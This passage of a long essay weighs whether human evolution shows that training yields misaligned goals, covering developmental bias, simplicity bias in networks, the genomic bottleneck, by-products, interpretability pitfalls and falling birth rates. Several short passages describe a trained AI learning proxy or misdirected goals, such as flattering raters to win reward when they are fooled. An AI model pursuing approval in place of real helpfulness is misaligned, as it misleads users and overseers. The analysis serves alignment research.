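*Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) argues that selection can also produce symmetry, because the best solutions to simple physical demands are often simple themselves. This cannot explain the symmetry in the tile simulation, where all 16-tile shapes were equally fit, but it could explain part of the symmetry in proteins.

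A less fit variant can take over a population if mutation produces it much more often than a fitter one. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, showed this with biomorphs, the branching line drawings that Richard Dawkins invented to demonstrate the power of selection. Nine genes determine each drawing. They started populations of 500 with a drawing that could mutate into either of two fitter ones. Mutations produced the moderately fit drawing about 50 times as often as the fittest one. In most runs, the moderately fit drawing took over before the fittest had appeared even once. Making the fittest drawing even fitter could not make it appear sooner.

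This effect differs from Sella and Hirsh's long-run equilibrium, which describes populations that have had time to try every genotype. Here the first sufficiently good variant takes over because it appears early. The researchers deliberately created conditions in which a population could get stuck, since all other drawings were lethal and the more common drawing could not mutate directly into the fittest. The result shows that the supply of variants can decide the outcome, but not how often it does.

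Human motives are very different from tiles and RNA. Johnston and colleagues accept that variation in complex traits affected by many genes may be nearly even in all directions, in which case their argument may fail. In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) responded to two critics who had pointed to asymmetries in the brain. They agreed that selection can favour asymmetry there, but added that testing for bias is hard because researchers need to know what could have evolved but did not. They predict that early forms should be simpler than later ones and that random mutations should mostly make forms simpler. Teeth and leaves provide some evidence for this, but nobody has comparable evidence about human motives.

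### A rival to selection or its background?

Gould and Lewontin treated constraints as competing with adaptive explanations, and thought constraints could matter more than selection in determining which paths evolution takes. People who build optimality models usually reply that every optimality model already includes constraints. In their view, constraints limit which variants are available and selection explains which of those evolves, so discovering a new constraint only means building a better model.

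According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ron Amundson resolved part of this dispute in 1994 by separating two meanings of "constraint". A constraint on adaptation exists when a population could reach a better form only by passing through worse ones. The intermediate forms can arise, but selection removes them. A constraint on form exists when development does not produce the variant at all. Optimality models are good at revealing constraints on adaptation, and studies of embryos are good at revealing constraints on form.

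Philosophers also ask whether something that merely limits evolution can cause anything. A bias is easier to count as a cause because it changes the odds of an outcome, as other causes do, while a strict boundary looks more like a background condition. The philosopher Roger Sansom proposed comparing lineages that have a given constraint with otherwise similar lineages that lack it. If they evolve differently, the constraint made a difference.

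The tile simulation suggests that adaptationists and their critics can both be right about the same shape. Selection explains why the winning shapes had 16 tiles, and the supply of variants explains why so many were symmetric. Jon Wilkins and Peter Godfrey-Smith make a similar point about scale. A population's form may be the best, or close to the best, among similar forms. But most of the forms one can imagine have never existed, and selection among similar forms does not explain why.

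The wider view matters more for the evolution argument. Selection may have chosen the best motives available to ancestral apes, but a desire for genetic fitness may not have been among them.

### A similar bias in neural networks

A fixed procedure also turns a neural network's weights into behaviour, and many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for the same bias in neural networks. Their small network took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave one yes-or-no answer. There are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible rules for assigning an answer to each set of inputs. They set the weights at random up to 10 billion times and counted how often each rule appeared. They found that simple rules appeared far more often than complex ones, and estimated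 that the probabilities of different rules span 39 orders of magnitude.

They took this bias to be the fundamental reason networks do well on examples they have not seen. They had no way to change the strength of the bias, so their experiments could not rule out some other cause. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, weakened the bias towards simplicity by using larger random starting weights in a certain kind of network. They trained such networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the rest. Networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes when the correct rule was simple, but all the networks did badly when it was very complex. A learner that chose at random, with equal probability, from all the rules that fit the training examples did no better than guessing.

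Later work has tried to separate this bias from the effect of gradient descent. Madhow and Wang (2026) proved in *Deep lifts* that a network can generalize even when its weights are drawn at random from all those that fit the training data. If a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data, a large one of width W and depth D chosen in this way has an error rate of at most about wdWD/n after n examples, ignoring slowly growing factors. The large network can contain the small one in an enormous number of ways, so most of the weight settings that fit the data behave like the small network.

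Gradient descent can find weights that work better on new data than weights chosen at random from those that fit the training data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared the two methods in small networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. With 30 handwritten digits as training data, the basic network recognized 58.7 per cent of new digits after gradient descent, against 28.5 per cent for typical random weights that fit them. With 600 digits, the figures were 88.5 and 75.0 per cent. The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the data grew, but these networks are tiny and unusual, so the results may not apply to others.

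A preference for simple rules helps only when the rule people want is simple compared with the alternatives. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe learning as a trade-off between the length of a rule and the length of the corrections its predictions need. Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits and needs half a bit of correction per example, while a better rule takes 100 bits and needs 0.2. The shortcut has the shorter total length until there are 300 examples, after which the better rule does. Marty and colleagues found that networks likewise start with simple, misleading shortcuts and move to more complex features when there is enough data to justify them.

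But if the shortcut is right on every training example, more examples of the same kind won't correct it. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze, for instance, every door seen in training is red, so the training data can't distinguish the goal of reaching doors from the goal of reaching red things. Simplicity bias then helps determine which goal the model learns, regardless of what the developers intended.

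### The genomic bottleneck

In animals, the small size of the genome compared with the brain also limits which minds selection can choose among. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argued that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that the genome encodes, but that the wiring diagram is far too complex for the genome to list every connection.

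*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares the capacity of the genome with the information needed to list the brain's connections. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which ones connect needs about 90,000 bits, and its genome could hold about 200 million. The human genome holds roughly a billion bits, but a list of the connections among the 10 billion or so neurons in the human cortex would take at least a million billion, about a million times as many. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) also puts the mismatch at six orders of magnitude or more. Selection preserves the sequence of only some 300 million letters of the human genome, which at two bits each would hold about 600 million bits.

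The genome must therefore encode rules, such as "neurons with this marker on their surface connect to neurons with that one". Shuvaev and colleagues tested how well a network built from such rules can perform. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognize handwritten digits while a second network, 322 times smaller, learned to generate those weights from labels on the neurons. With the generated weights, the first network recognized 94 per cent of new digits without further training, compared with about 98 per cent for an ordinary trained network. At 1,038-fold compression, it recognized 79 per cent. The experiment shows that a small code can specify this ability, but not that mutation and selection would find the code, because both networks learned by gradient descent.

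A small genome can produce elaborate behaviour. Spiders build webs soon after birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and Zador notes that pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. The genome's small size alone therefore does not explain why people lack an inborn desire for fitness.

Alex Turner gave a more specific reason in 2022, arguing that genes cannot easily specify concepts that a brain learns. A gene can direct one type of cell to connect to another because both types appear in every normal brain. But the neurons that come to represent "death" or "wealth" depend on a person's experience, and they carry no label that a gene could have evolved to target. Turner compared the task to finding a particular concept inside a trained neural network, but harder, because the genome has to specify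 the search before the brain has learned anything.

Genes can get round this by using cues. Monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces when they first see them, and human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth. Zador proposes that inborn circuits pick out faces in general, and that individual faces are learned from experience. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees. This is nearly always its mother, so the cue attaches the gosling to a particular individual that no gene could describe. But the cue can mislead, and hatchlings have also followed people.

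Turner's argument is plausible, but it doesn't prove that genes cannot directly make people care about abstract concepts. People care about things such as status and fairness, which seem hard to reduce to a sight or a smell, and nobody knows in detail how genes contribute to this. People may learn these concerns from simpler rewards, as Turner thinks, or a more direct genetic mechanism may have evolved that nobody has yet noticed.

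### Why no ancestor wanted genetic fitness

Genetic fitness is an even harder case than death or wealth because ancestral brains had no concept of it. Wilhelm Johannsen coined the word "gene" in 1909, and Hamilton defined inclusive fitness in 1964. No earlier mutation could have made a person want to maximize inclusive fitness unless it also supplied the concept, and Hubinger and colleagues had already noted how much inborn knowledge that would take. Because no ancestral humans wanted genetic fitness, selection could not have eliminated that desire.

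People could think about children and grandchildren long before they knew about genes, so they had the concept needed to want many descendants. But genes may have had no way to attach desire to that concept, except through cues such as an infant's face. Genetic fitness was therefore almost certainly unavailable as a goal, but it is much less certain that having many descendants was. Yudkowsky's statement that humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness concerns the first of these goals.

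Defenders of the evolution argument can treat this as the mechanism behind proxies in general. Selection favours whatever improves results now, and the available improvements are mostly responses to cues. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares extend this reasoning to AI, writing that gradient descent tends to pick up whatever most easily makes behaviour more useful right away. They think it fairly likely that a superintelligence trained this way would pass through a stage with many shallow drives, rather like a squirrel's, and inherit a mixture of misdirected goals from it. Marty and colleagues' results lend this some support, since their networks learned the simple shortcuts first.

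Critics attribute the absence of a variant that pursued fitness itself to a limit specific to genomes. A language model, by contrast, learns from an enormous amount of text before its developers reward it for being helpful, so it already has a concept of helpfulness when the rewards begin. Having the concept also affects how simple the goal is to describe. An ancestral brain would have needed a very long description to build the idea of fitness from nothing, while a system that already has the relevant idea might need only a short addition to make it a goal.

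The critics' point considerably weakens the human case as evidence. Training of any kind might produce proxies even when the system can represent the real target, or it might produce them only when the system cannot. Both hypotheses predict that ancestral humans, who could not represent genetic fitness, would end up with proxies, so the fact that they did does not favor either. Yudkowsky's use of the human case to argue against training on an exact loss function depends on the first hypothesis.

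Defenders can answer that people now understand genetic fitness and still don't want it. This shows that a mind can learn what criterion shaped it without adopting that criterion. But people learned about fitness after their basic motives were in place, and selection has had only two or three generations to act since 1964. The comparison therefore fits an AI system whose goals settle before it understands its training objective, and fits much less well if training keeps changing those goals afterward.

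A system that can represent the objective may still not learn what its developers want. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that "do what is genuinely helpful" and "do what makes people say it is helpful" can fit the same training data. A capable language model can represent both, and if the people who rate its answers are sometimes fooled, pursuing the second goal earns more reward, as flattery did in their chatbot example.

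## By-products and the problem of dividing a mind into traits

A trait can also spread because it is linked to another trait that selection favours, as longer front legs came with longer hind legs in the jumping rodent. Some human motives may be by-products of this kind. To identify them, a researcher first has to decide what counts as a single motive, and biologists have run into the same problem with bones.

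Humans are the only living primates with a bony chin, and Neanderthals lacked one. Biologists have suggested that it strengthens the jaw for chewing, helps with speech or attracts mates. Gould and Lewontin thought the chin was a result of how the lower jaw grows, rather than a separate part. The jaw grows in two regions, one that holds the teeth and one that forms the bone below them. If the upper region shrinks more than the lower one as a species evolves, the lower one sticks out. On this view, the chin needs no explanation beyond the one for why human teeth and faces became smaller.

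Nathan Holton and colleagues studied jaw measurements taken from about forty people as they grew up, and in 2015 reported no sign that a more prominent chin helped the jaw resist the forces of chewing. James Pampush argued the same year that the front of the jaw had changed unusually fast in the human lineage, which he took as evidence of selection. But selection for a smaller face could have produced the same rapid change. If the chin is only a by-product of how two regions of the jaw grow, even plausible accounts of its purpose are false.

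Motives are even harder to divide up than jaws. A person who loves ice cream likes sweetness, fat and cold. Selection may have acted on each of those likings, but it never acted on a liking for ice cream, because ice cream did not exist yet.

### Telling the kinds apart

Even a trait that is a real unit, and useful, may have evolved for a reason other than its current use. Darwin noted that the gaps between the skull bones of young mammals help them through the birth canal. Young birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs, have the gaps too, so the gaps did not evolve to ease birth. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, proposed the term "exaptation" for a feature that now raises fitness but that selection did not build for its current role. The feature may have had an earlier role or none.

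Gould and Vrba's main example was feathers, which many biologists thought had first kept animals warm. They wrote that finding a small, feathered running dinosaur ancestral to birds would settle whether feathers came before flight. Since the 1990s, fossil hunters in China have found many feathered dinosaurs that could not fly.

Some biologists see no need for the word "exaptation". Why Evolution Is True's *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015) points out that penguins' flippers are wings that selection has modified for swimming, and calls this ordinary adaptation. Dennett argued that every adaptation counts as an exaptation if you trace it back far enough. In *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels*, Buss, Haselton and colleagues (1998) accept that the difference between the two may be one of degree but think the distinction is still useful. For instance, the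 origin of feathers as insulation explains features of them that don't help with flight.

Buss and colleagues, who are mostly evolutionary psychologists, wrote in reply to Gould. In 1991 he had suggested that religion, reading, the fine arts, commerce and war were side effects of a large brain, and that such by-products were a mountain beside the "adaptive molehill". They answered that a claim about a by-product needs evidence as much as a claim about an adaptation does, and they set out what each should show:

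| Claim | What its supporters have to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | The trait suits one task so precisely, efficiently and reliably that chance or a side effect is an unlikely explanation | The eye |
| Exaptation | What the trait was before, what put it to a new use, and how that use helped survival or reproduction | Feathers in flight |
| By-product | Which adaptation it comes with, and why the two go together | The whiteness of bones, which comes from their calcium |

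They also distinguished two ways an old part can get a new use. Selection can adapt the part, as it adapted feathers for flight, or people can use it differently because of motives they already have, as when they use their hands for tennis and their eyes for reading. Most of the uses on Gould's list are of the second kind, and they need not have increased anyone's reproduction.

The test for adaptation misses some adaptations. Downes (2015), in *Evolutionary Psychology, Adaptation and Design*, points out that the number of eggs a bird lays can be an adaptation even though it has no intricate parts to examine. The same may be true of a simple preference.

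A second dispute is about the order in which researchers should test explanations. Andrews, Gangestad and Matthews (2002), in *How to carry out an exaptationist program*, hold that researchers must test and reject the adaptive explanations before they can establish that a trait is a by-product. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd replies that this treats "by-product" as a label for a failed search for a function. In *Adaptationism and the Logic of Research Questions* (2015), she argues that the question "What is the function of this trait?" allows only a function as an answer, while asking whether the trait has a function lets a researcher weigh evidence for a by-product directly. William Bausman, another philosopher, thinks she mischaracterizes the adaptationists' method. Her point about evidence holds even if he is right, because researchers can look directly for what the last row of the table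 requires.

Buss and colleagues also listed thirty discoveries about people that came from thinking about adaptation, and said they could not find one that came from thinking about exaptations or by-products. This is fair evidence that adaptation had been the more fruitful idea by 1998, but it also reflects what psychologists had been looking for. Some entries were also disputed. Lloyd and Feldman (2002), in *A View From Evolutionary Biology*, objected that the only evidence for one of them, a mental procedure for detecting cheats, was a pen-and-paper reasoning test.

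### Orgasm, music and religion

The female orgasm is the best-studied candidate for a by-product in human psychology. Donald Symons proposed in 1979 that women have orgasms for the same sort of reason that men have nipples. Male and female embryos share a basic body plan until hormones act on the male at about eight weeks. Selection favours nipples in women and orgasm in men, and each sex develops some form of the other's trait. This also answers the objection that a useless trait should disappear, since selection on one sex maintains the tissues in both.

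Lloyd defended this account in a 2005 book, *The Case of the Female Orgasm*, and has added evidence since. By her count, 37 studies covering 148,346 women show that about 90 per cent have an orgasm at some point but only about 20 per cent reliably do so from intercourse. Such a low rate from intercourse would be odd if orgasm had evolved to reward or assist conception. The leading adaptive account holds that orgasm draws in sperm and so favours the better of several mates, but Lloyd judges that the evidence is against orgasm drawing in sperm. She also cites a study of more than 8,000 women by Brendan Zietsch and Pekka Santtila, which found no genetic correlation between orgasm and number of children. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a trait that once led to more births might no longer do so with contraception, though Zietsch and Santtila argue against this reading.

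The same two researchers reported the most awkward finding for Lloyd's side in a 2011 study of Finnish twins and siblings. If women's orgasms depend on selection in men, one might expect brothers and sisters to resemble each other in how readily they reach orgasm. Same-sex siblings did resemble each other, but brothers and sisters did not. Lloyd and her co-workers replied that the study had compared different things in the two sexes, and that men and women could share the development of orgasm without sharing the remaining variation in it.

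Some adaptationists have abandoned the sperm-transport explanation of female orgasm but still consider orgasm an adaptation. *An evolutionary behaviorist perspective on orgasm* (2016) argues that orgasm is too complex to have evolved mainly for moving sperm, and that it is well designed to make women have sex more often with desirable partners.

Mihaela Pavličev and Günter Wagner propose a third account, that the human orgasm descends from a reflex by which mating triggers the release of eggs in rabbits and some other mammals. Symons compared women with men, whereas Pavličev and Wagner compare women with the females of other species, as Basanta and Nuño de la Rosa (2022) explain in *The female orgasm and the homology concept in evolutionary biology*. PBS's *Rabbit study hints at the origins of the female orgasm* describes how Pavličev and Wagner's team tested the link. They gave 12 female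 rabbits fluoxetine, an antidepressant that often suppresses orgasm in people, for two weeks and then mated them all with one male. The treated rabbits released about 30 per cent fewer eggs than untreated ones.

The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *A Frank Look at Female Orgasms and Rabbits*, called the paper "very weak". Fluoxetine acts on much of the brain, so it could reduce ovulation without any connection to orgasm. David Puts, who defends an adaptive account, and Lloyd, who rejects one, both praised the study in the Yale Daily News. The study is compatible with both views, because even if orgasm originated in ancient ovulation, selection may or may not have favoured it for anything since. The by-product account currently has better support than any particular function, but the twin study leaves the question unsettled.

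Music is harder to judge because the evidence fits several explanations. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), the psychologist Steven Pinker called it "auditory cheesecake". People invented cheesecake, and it appeals to them because it stimulates, all at once, the tastes they had already evolved for ripe fruit, fats and fresh water. Pinker suggested that music similarly stimulates faculties that evolved for language, for picking out sounds and for recognizing emotional cries.

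Critics reply that music is too widespread, and appears too early in life, to be a by-product. Samuel Mehr and colleagues found song in every society they examined, and later work found that American babies relaxed more to foreign lullabies than to other foreign songs. In 2021 Mehr's group proposed that music evolved as a signal, for instance of a parent's attention to an infant, while Patrick Savage and colleagues argued that it evolved to bond groups. But the neuroscientist Aniruddh Patel points out that every society also makes fire, which nobody considers a biological adaptation. Lullabies might calm babies because they imitate a soothing voice, as Pinker's account would predict. Some people hear normally and enjoy other rewards but get no pleasure from music. This shows that musical pleasure depends on something specific in the brain, perhaps a connection between hearing and reward,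 but it doesn't show that selection built that connection for music.

Religion presents the same difficulty as the chin. Belief in spirits, group ritual and moral rules backed by gods often occur together but may have separate histories. The psychologist Justin Barrett traced belief in spirits to a readiness to detect agents. Mistaking the wind for a predator does little harm, but missing a predator can be fatal, so selection would favour people who see agents too often. This explanation at least identifies the adaptation and its link to the by-product, as Buss and colleagues require. Rituals that demand sacrifice, by contrast, may themselves be useful because they hold groups together. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler studied 83 communes in nineteenth-century America and found that religious communes lasted longer if they demanded more sacrifices of their members, while secular ones did not.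 But communes form and break up within a few years, so this finding concerns the survival of customs and provides little evidence about genes.

### The evidence for a sweet tooth

The evolution argument's most common example has much better support. Buss and colleagues offered no evidence when they wrote that tastes for sugar and fat "presumably" helped human ancestors, but geneticists have since found a good deal of evidence that the taste for sugar did.

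Mammals taste sugar with a receptor made of two proteins. In 2005 Xia Li and colleagues found that the gene for one of these proteins is broken in domestic cats, tigers and cheetahs, with the same 247 DNA letters missing in all three. Cats are indifferent to sugar. In 2012 Peihua Jiang and colleagues examined twelve other carnivores and found the gene broken in seven, including sea lions and spotted hyenas. The damage differed between species, so the gene had broken independently several times. This is expected if selection preserves the receptor in animals that eat sugary food and mutations accumulate in those that do not. Cats may have lost the gene before they turned to meat, but either way the gene survived in animals for which sugar mattered.

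Some birds evolved a new way to taste sugar. Birds lack the gene that is broken in cats, and chickens show little interest in sugar. Hummingbirds, however, live largely on nectar. In 2014 Maude Baldwin and colleagues showed that the hummingbird's receptor for savoury flavours, which in other birds responds to amino acids, had changed so that it also responds to sugar. Later research found that the same receptor had changed independently in songbirds, through different mutations. The hummingbird's receptor is an exaptation in Gould and Vrba's sense, followed by further adaptation.

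Olson and Arroyo-Santos argue in *How to Study Adaptation and Why to Do It That Way* that an adaptive explanation becomes solid when three kinds of evidence support it: comparisons between species, studies of variation within populations, and models of why one form works better. For sweet taste, the strongest of these is the comparison between species. A model is also easy to supply, since sugar provides energy. However, a taste receptor only detects sugar, and the argument is about liking it. The best evidence on liking is that newborn babies relax their faces and suck more eagerly when given sugar water, before they have learned anything about food.

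Other examples have much less evidence behind them. Pinker's suggestion that people enjoy the coldness of cheesecake because cool water was fresh water is reasonable, but so are several rival suggestions. Yudkowsky and Soares's idea that a small genome favoured real friendliness because it was a simple solution also has no comparable record of losses and gains across species. Olson and Arroyo-Santos use the giraffe to show the weakness of such explanations. Long necks may have evolved for reaching leaves or for fights between males, and if the only evidence is that giraffes have long necks, nobody can tell which. Friendliness may well be an adaptation, but an explanation of why it evolved is still a poor basis for predicting what another process will produce.

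### If a valued goal is a by-product

If Pinker is right about music, the love of it was never itself a proxy for fitness, although the likings it draws on may have been. It still supports one of the evolution argument's conclusions, that selection can produce goals nobody could have predicted from its criterion, and perhaps supports it better than sugar does. Yudkowsky and Soares's aliens, who know that humans evolved to seek energy, could predict that people would like energy-rich food. If they knew only that selection favours reproduction, they would have had no reason to predict string quartets, yet some people arrange their whole lives around music.

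By-products are weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's claim about strict optimization, because selection never acted on them. A writer who lists music, art and humour as separate failures of optimization may be counting several by-products.

A proxy serves the original criterion until conditions change, whereas a by-product can be present from the beginning without serving it, provided that it does little harm or comes with something whose benefit outweighs the harm. The by-product may then become much more harmful when conditions change, as when recorded music lets a person listen all day. If training can produce goals in this way, a developer would not find them by looking for proxies that had been rewarded, because these goals would not have been rewarded. A by-product also does not inherently conflict with the original criterion, and many people who love music have large families.

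### Just-so stories about trained networks

Researchers who find a pattern they can interpret inside a neural network may be tempted to infer that the network uses it. Biologists face the same temptation when they assume that the chin is an adaptation. Naomi Saphra (2023), in *Interpretability Creationism*, criticizes methods that examine only the finished network and ignore how training produced it. She warns that a pattern may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, if it was useful early in training but not later. It may also be a side effect that was never useful.

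One of her examples is the claim that language models represent grammar as a tree. The evidence is that words close together on a sentence's grammatical tree have similar representations, but this might be because such words often occur together, as "football" and "match" do. During training, some models learn local patterns first and pick up long-distance ones more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases. This is better evidence for a tree than the similarity between the finished representations.

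Saphra nearly told such a story herself. She and her co-authors trained many text classifiers from different random starting points and found that they fell into clusters that handled new examples differently. They suspected that training had trapped the classifiers in separate regions, but one cluster might just have held slower learners on their way to the other. When they checked versions saved during training, the classifiers at the centre of each cluster were becoming more firmly attached to it, though some others moved to the better one. She recommends such checks generally but grants that claims about causes also need experiments.

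Angelica Chen, Saphra and colleagues carried out such an experiment in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2024). In BERT-style language models, some components learn to track grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. When the researchers retrained models while suppressing this pattern, the models did not develop normal grammatical ability, so the pattern was not just a side effect. Suppressing it only briefly, early in training, produced a better model than leaving it alone, because the pattern had been competing with other useful ones. The researchers could not have learned either fact by studying only the finished network.

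*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Thomas Heap and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger reason for caution. Sparse autoencoders are a widely used tool for breaking a network's activity into features that people can label. Heap and colleagues applied them to language models with random weights, and by common automatic measures the features were about as interpretable as those from trained models. These features could not have been learned for any purpose, because the models had not been trained. So if a researcher labels a feature in a chatbot as responding to flattery, the label alone does not show that the chatbot has learned to seek approval.

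## Whether humans pursue their own reproduction

The evolution argument's second premise is that humans do not pursue fitness now. The argument needs this premise even if selection favoured hunger, sexual desire and parental care for their effects on reproduction. People's behaviour and their motives provide separate tests of it.

### The fall in birth rates

Women worldwide had about five children each on average in the 1960s, 3.3 in 1990 and 2.2 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025). With low mortality and no migration, a population needs about 2.1 births per woman, called the replacement level, to stay the same size. Fertility is below that level in 55 per cent of countries and territories, where more than two thirds of the world's people live. In China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine, it is below 1.0.

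The population is still growing because past birth rates left a large number of young adults. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts it at 8.2 billion in 2024 and projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the peak in 2056, according to Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026). In an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they judge that humanity is probably already below replacement for the first time. The estimates of present-day fertility are closer than they look, since replacement takes more than 2.1 births per woman where many children die.

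Researchers disagree about why birth rates fell. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares several evolutionary explanations, including two that treat low fertility as bad for fitness. According to the first, people never evolved a way to choose the best family size, because sex was enough to produce children until contraception made it possible to have one without the other. In the second, the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan argues that people evolved to seek wealth and status and to balance the number of their children against those goals. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost without limit on a child's skills, so they have fewer children and spend more on each.

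*The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* lists other changes that also favor smaller families. Children no longer pay for their upkeep by working, relatives who might have helped raise them live further away, and lower risks make money spent on a child less likely to be wasted.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick doubt that any of the usual explanations fits the pattern, because the surprising declines in fertility have been in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. They conjecture that modern life as a whole makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. The blog Marginal Revolution suggests that the slow, uneven spread of birth control may explain more of the decline than they think.

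The proxy for fitness in the evolution argument depends on which explanation is right. If contraception is the main cause of low birth rates, the proxy is the desire for sex, which used to lead to children and no longer does. If Kaplan is right, the proxy is parents' ambition for themselves and their children, which would lower birth rates even among people who planned every pregnancy.

### Whether small families pay off later

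A small family could still be good for fitness if its advantages helped the children eventually leave more descendants. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, looked for such a trade-off in church registers covering three generations of Finns from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They found evidence that the more children a woman had, the less well those children survived or reproduced.

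Researchers long relied on theory to judge whether people in rich countries still maximize their fitness. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that behavioural ecologists, who study behaviour as a response to selection, mostly assumed that people in industrial societies do not. In many early studies of low fertility, researchers examined whether it could increase fitness in the long run, but had no data on what people actually did.

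In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) followed the biological descendants of 13,672 people to the end of 2009. This cohort included everyone born alive at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden from 1915 to 1929, except people they could not trace and people who emigrated for good before the age of 60. The cohort's parents had 3.2 children on average, and the cohort members had 1.7.

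Cohort members who grew up in families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more. They also had higher incomes and were much more likely to go to university. The benefit was greatest in families that already had high status. Most of these advantages also reached the cohort's children and grandchildren, but in weaker form. The size of the family that cohort members grew up in explained 2.0 per cent of the variation in education among the members themselves, 1.1 per cent among their children and 0.3 per cent among their grandchildren.

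None of this produced more descendants. The children and grandchildren of people from small families were no more likely to survive to 16 or to marry by 40, and they did not have more children.

Goodman and colleagues then asked how many children would have maximized a cohort member's fitness. They estimated how many more children each living descendant would have and multiplied that number by the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member. For example, a granddaughter expected to have 1.6 more children adds a quarter of 1.6, or 0.4. The sum of these amounts is the cohort member's estimated fitness. It rose in nearly a straight line with the number of children across the whole range, with a correlation of 0.84, rather than peaking at a moderate number as it would have if small families increased fitness. The best number of children was therefore far above the average of 1.7 that people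 had.

Parents who limited their families had the successful children Kaplan thinks they wanted, but had fewer descendants as a result. This is the best evidence that a human proxy has diverged from fitness in the way the evolution argument describes. Contraception cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the cohort started their families in the 1940s and 1950s, before anyone could buy the pill.

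Goodman and colleagues studied only one region of Sweden and had no genetic data. Bolund (2017) notes that other findings conflict over how well the number of children predicts long-term fitness. Sweden also stayed out of both world wars and built an unusually generous welfare state, so we cannot tell from these four generations whether wealth would save a family line in a famine or an invasion. Someone who believes that small families leave more descendants over many centuries could appeal to such disasters, but would need evidence that they happen often enough.

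The time span also matters in the Swedish data. High-status families had about as many grandchildren as other families, but fewer great-grandchildren by 2009 because they had children later. Earlier parenthood did not necessarily make the other families fitter, because shorter generations make a shrinking population shrink faster. If each generation is 85 per cent as large as the last, a family line with four generations in a century falls to 52 per cent of its size, while one with three falls to 61 per cent.

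### Limiting families before modern contraception

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky lists contraception among the new technologies that broke the link between human desires and reproduction. Sotala objects that people controlled the size of their families long before. He takes South American examples from *The Anthropology of Childhood*, a survey by the anthropologist David Lancy. The Ache, forest foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family and left any others in the jungle. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, two researchers recorded 141 births, of which 54 ended in infanticide, often because the mother was not yet in a stable relationship.

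Parents also used gentler methods. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* describes how !Kung mothers in the Kalahari carry their children for longer where predators are common, which delays the next pregnancy. Sotala argues that sexual desire was never enough to produce a surviving child. A baby dies without care, so parents must always have had a separate desire to keep their children alive and weighed it against other things.

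Sotala argues that people still do this weighing in the same way. Foragers want few children because they have to carry small ones from camp to camp and feed them into their teens, while farmers want many because they can put them to work early. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers. If so, modern couples with one child are doing what their ancestors would have done in a situation that felt similar. Sotala sees no sign that humans have replaced the mixture of desires that selection gave them.

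A reader replied that the evolution argument does not require new desires, only that the old ones now lead to far fewer surviving children than they used to. Sotala accepted that version. He was objecting to a stronger one, in which human behaviour has lost all connection with what selection favoured, and he thought many readers understood the argument that way.

Infanticide can raise fitness, so it supports the critics less than it seems to. A forager mother who can carry only one small child through the forest may lose both if she tries to keep two. If she kills the newborn, she can have another baby later and may end up with more surviving children. The Swedish parents faced no such danger, and each child they did not have reduced their expected number of descendants. The forager and the Swedish parents may have the same motives, as Sotala thinks, but only the Swedish parents' decision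 lowers fitness.

### What people want

Most people want children. Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis* describes a United Nations Population Fund survey of 14,000 people in countries including the United States, Germany, Nigeria and Thailand. Most thought two or three children ideal, and they blamed the cost of living, insecure work, housing and the lack of a suitable partner for having fewer. The United Nations also reports that people in low-fertility countries tend to have fewer children than they want, while unintended pregnancies remain common where fertility is high. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which only 22 per cent of those polled neither had children nor wanted any.

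So part of the fall in birth rates comes from obstacles and is weak evidence about people's goals. But even if everybody had the two or three children they wanted, they would still have far fewer than they could raise. In one exchange about the evolution argument, a critic of the optimists said that if people's goals agreed more closely with fitness, men would pay their life savings to become sperm donors.

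Soares tests whether people pursue their own reproduction by imagining a series of offers. In the first, someone proposes to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a module that calculates how to promote your fitness, and does so better than the enjoyment did. The change would leave you exactly as attractive to mates as before. Soares would refuse, and he thinks that anyone who notices why they want to refuse will find that their reason is not the number of grandchildren they would have.

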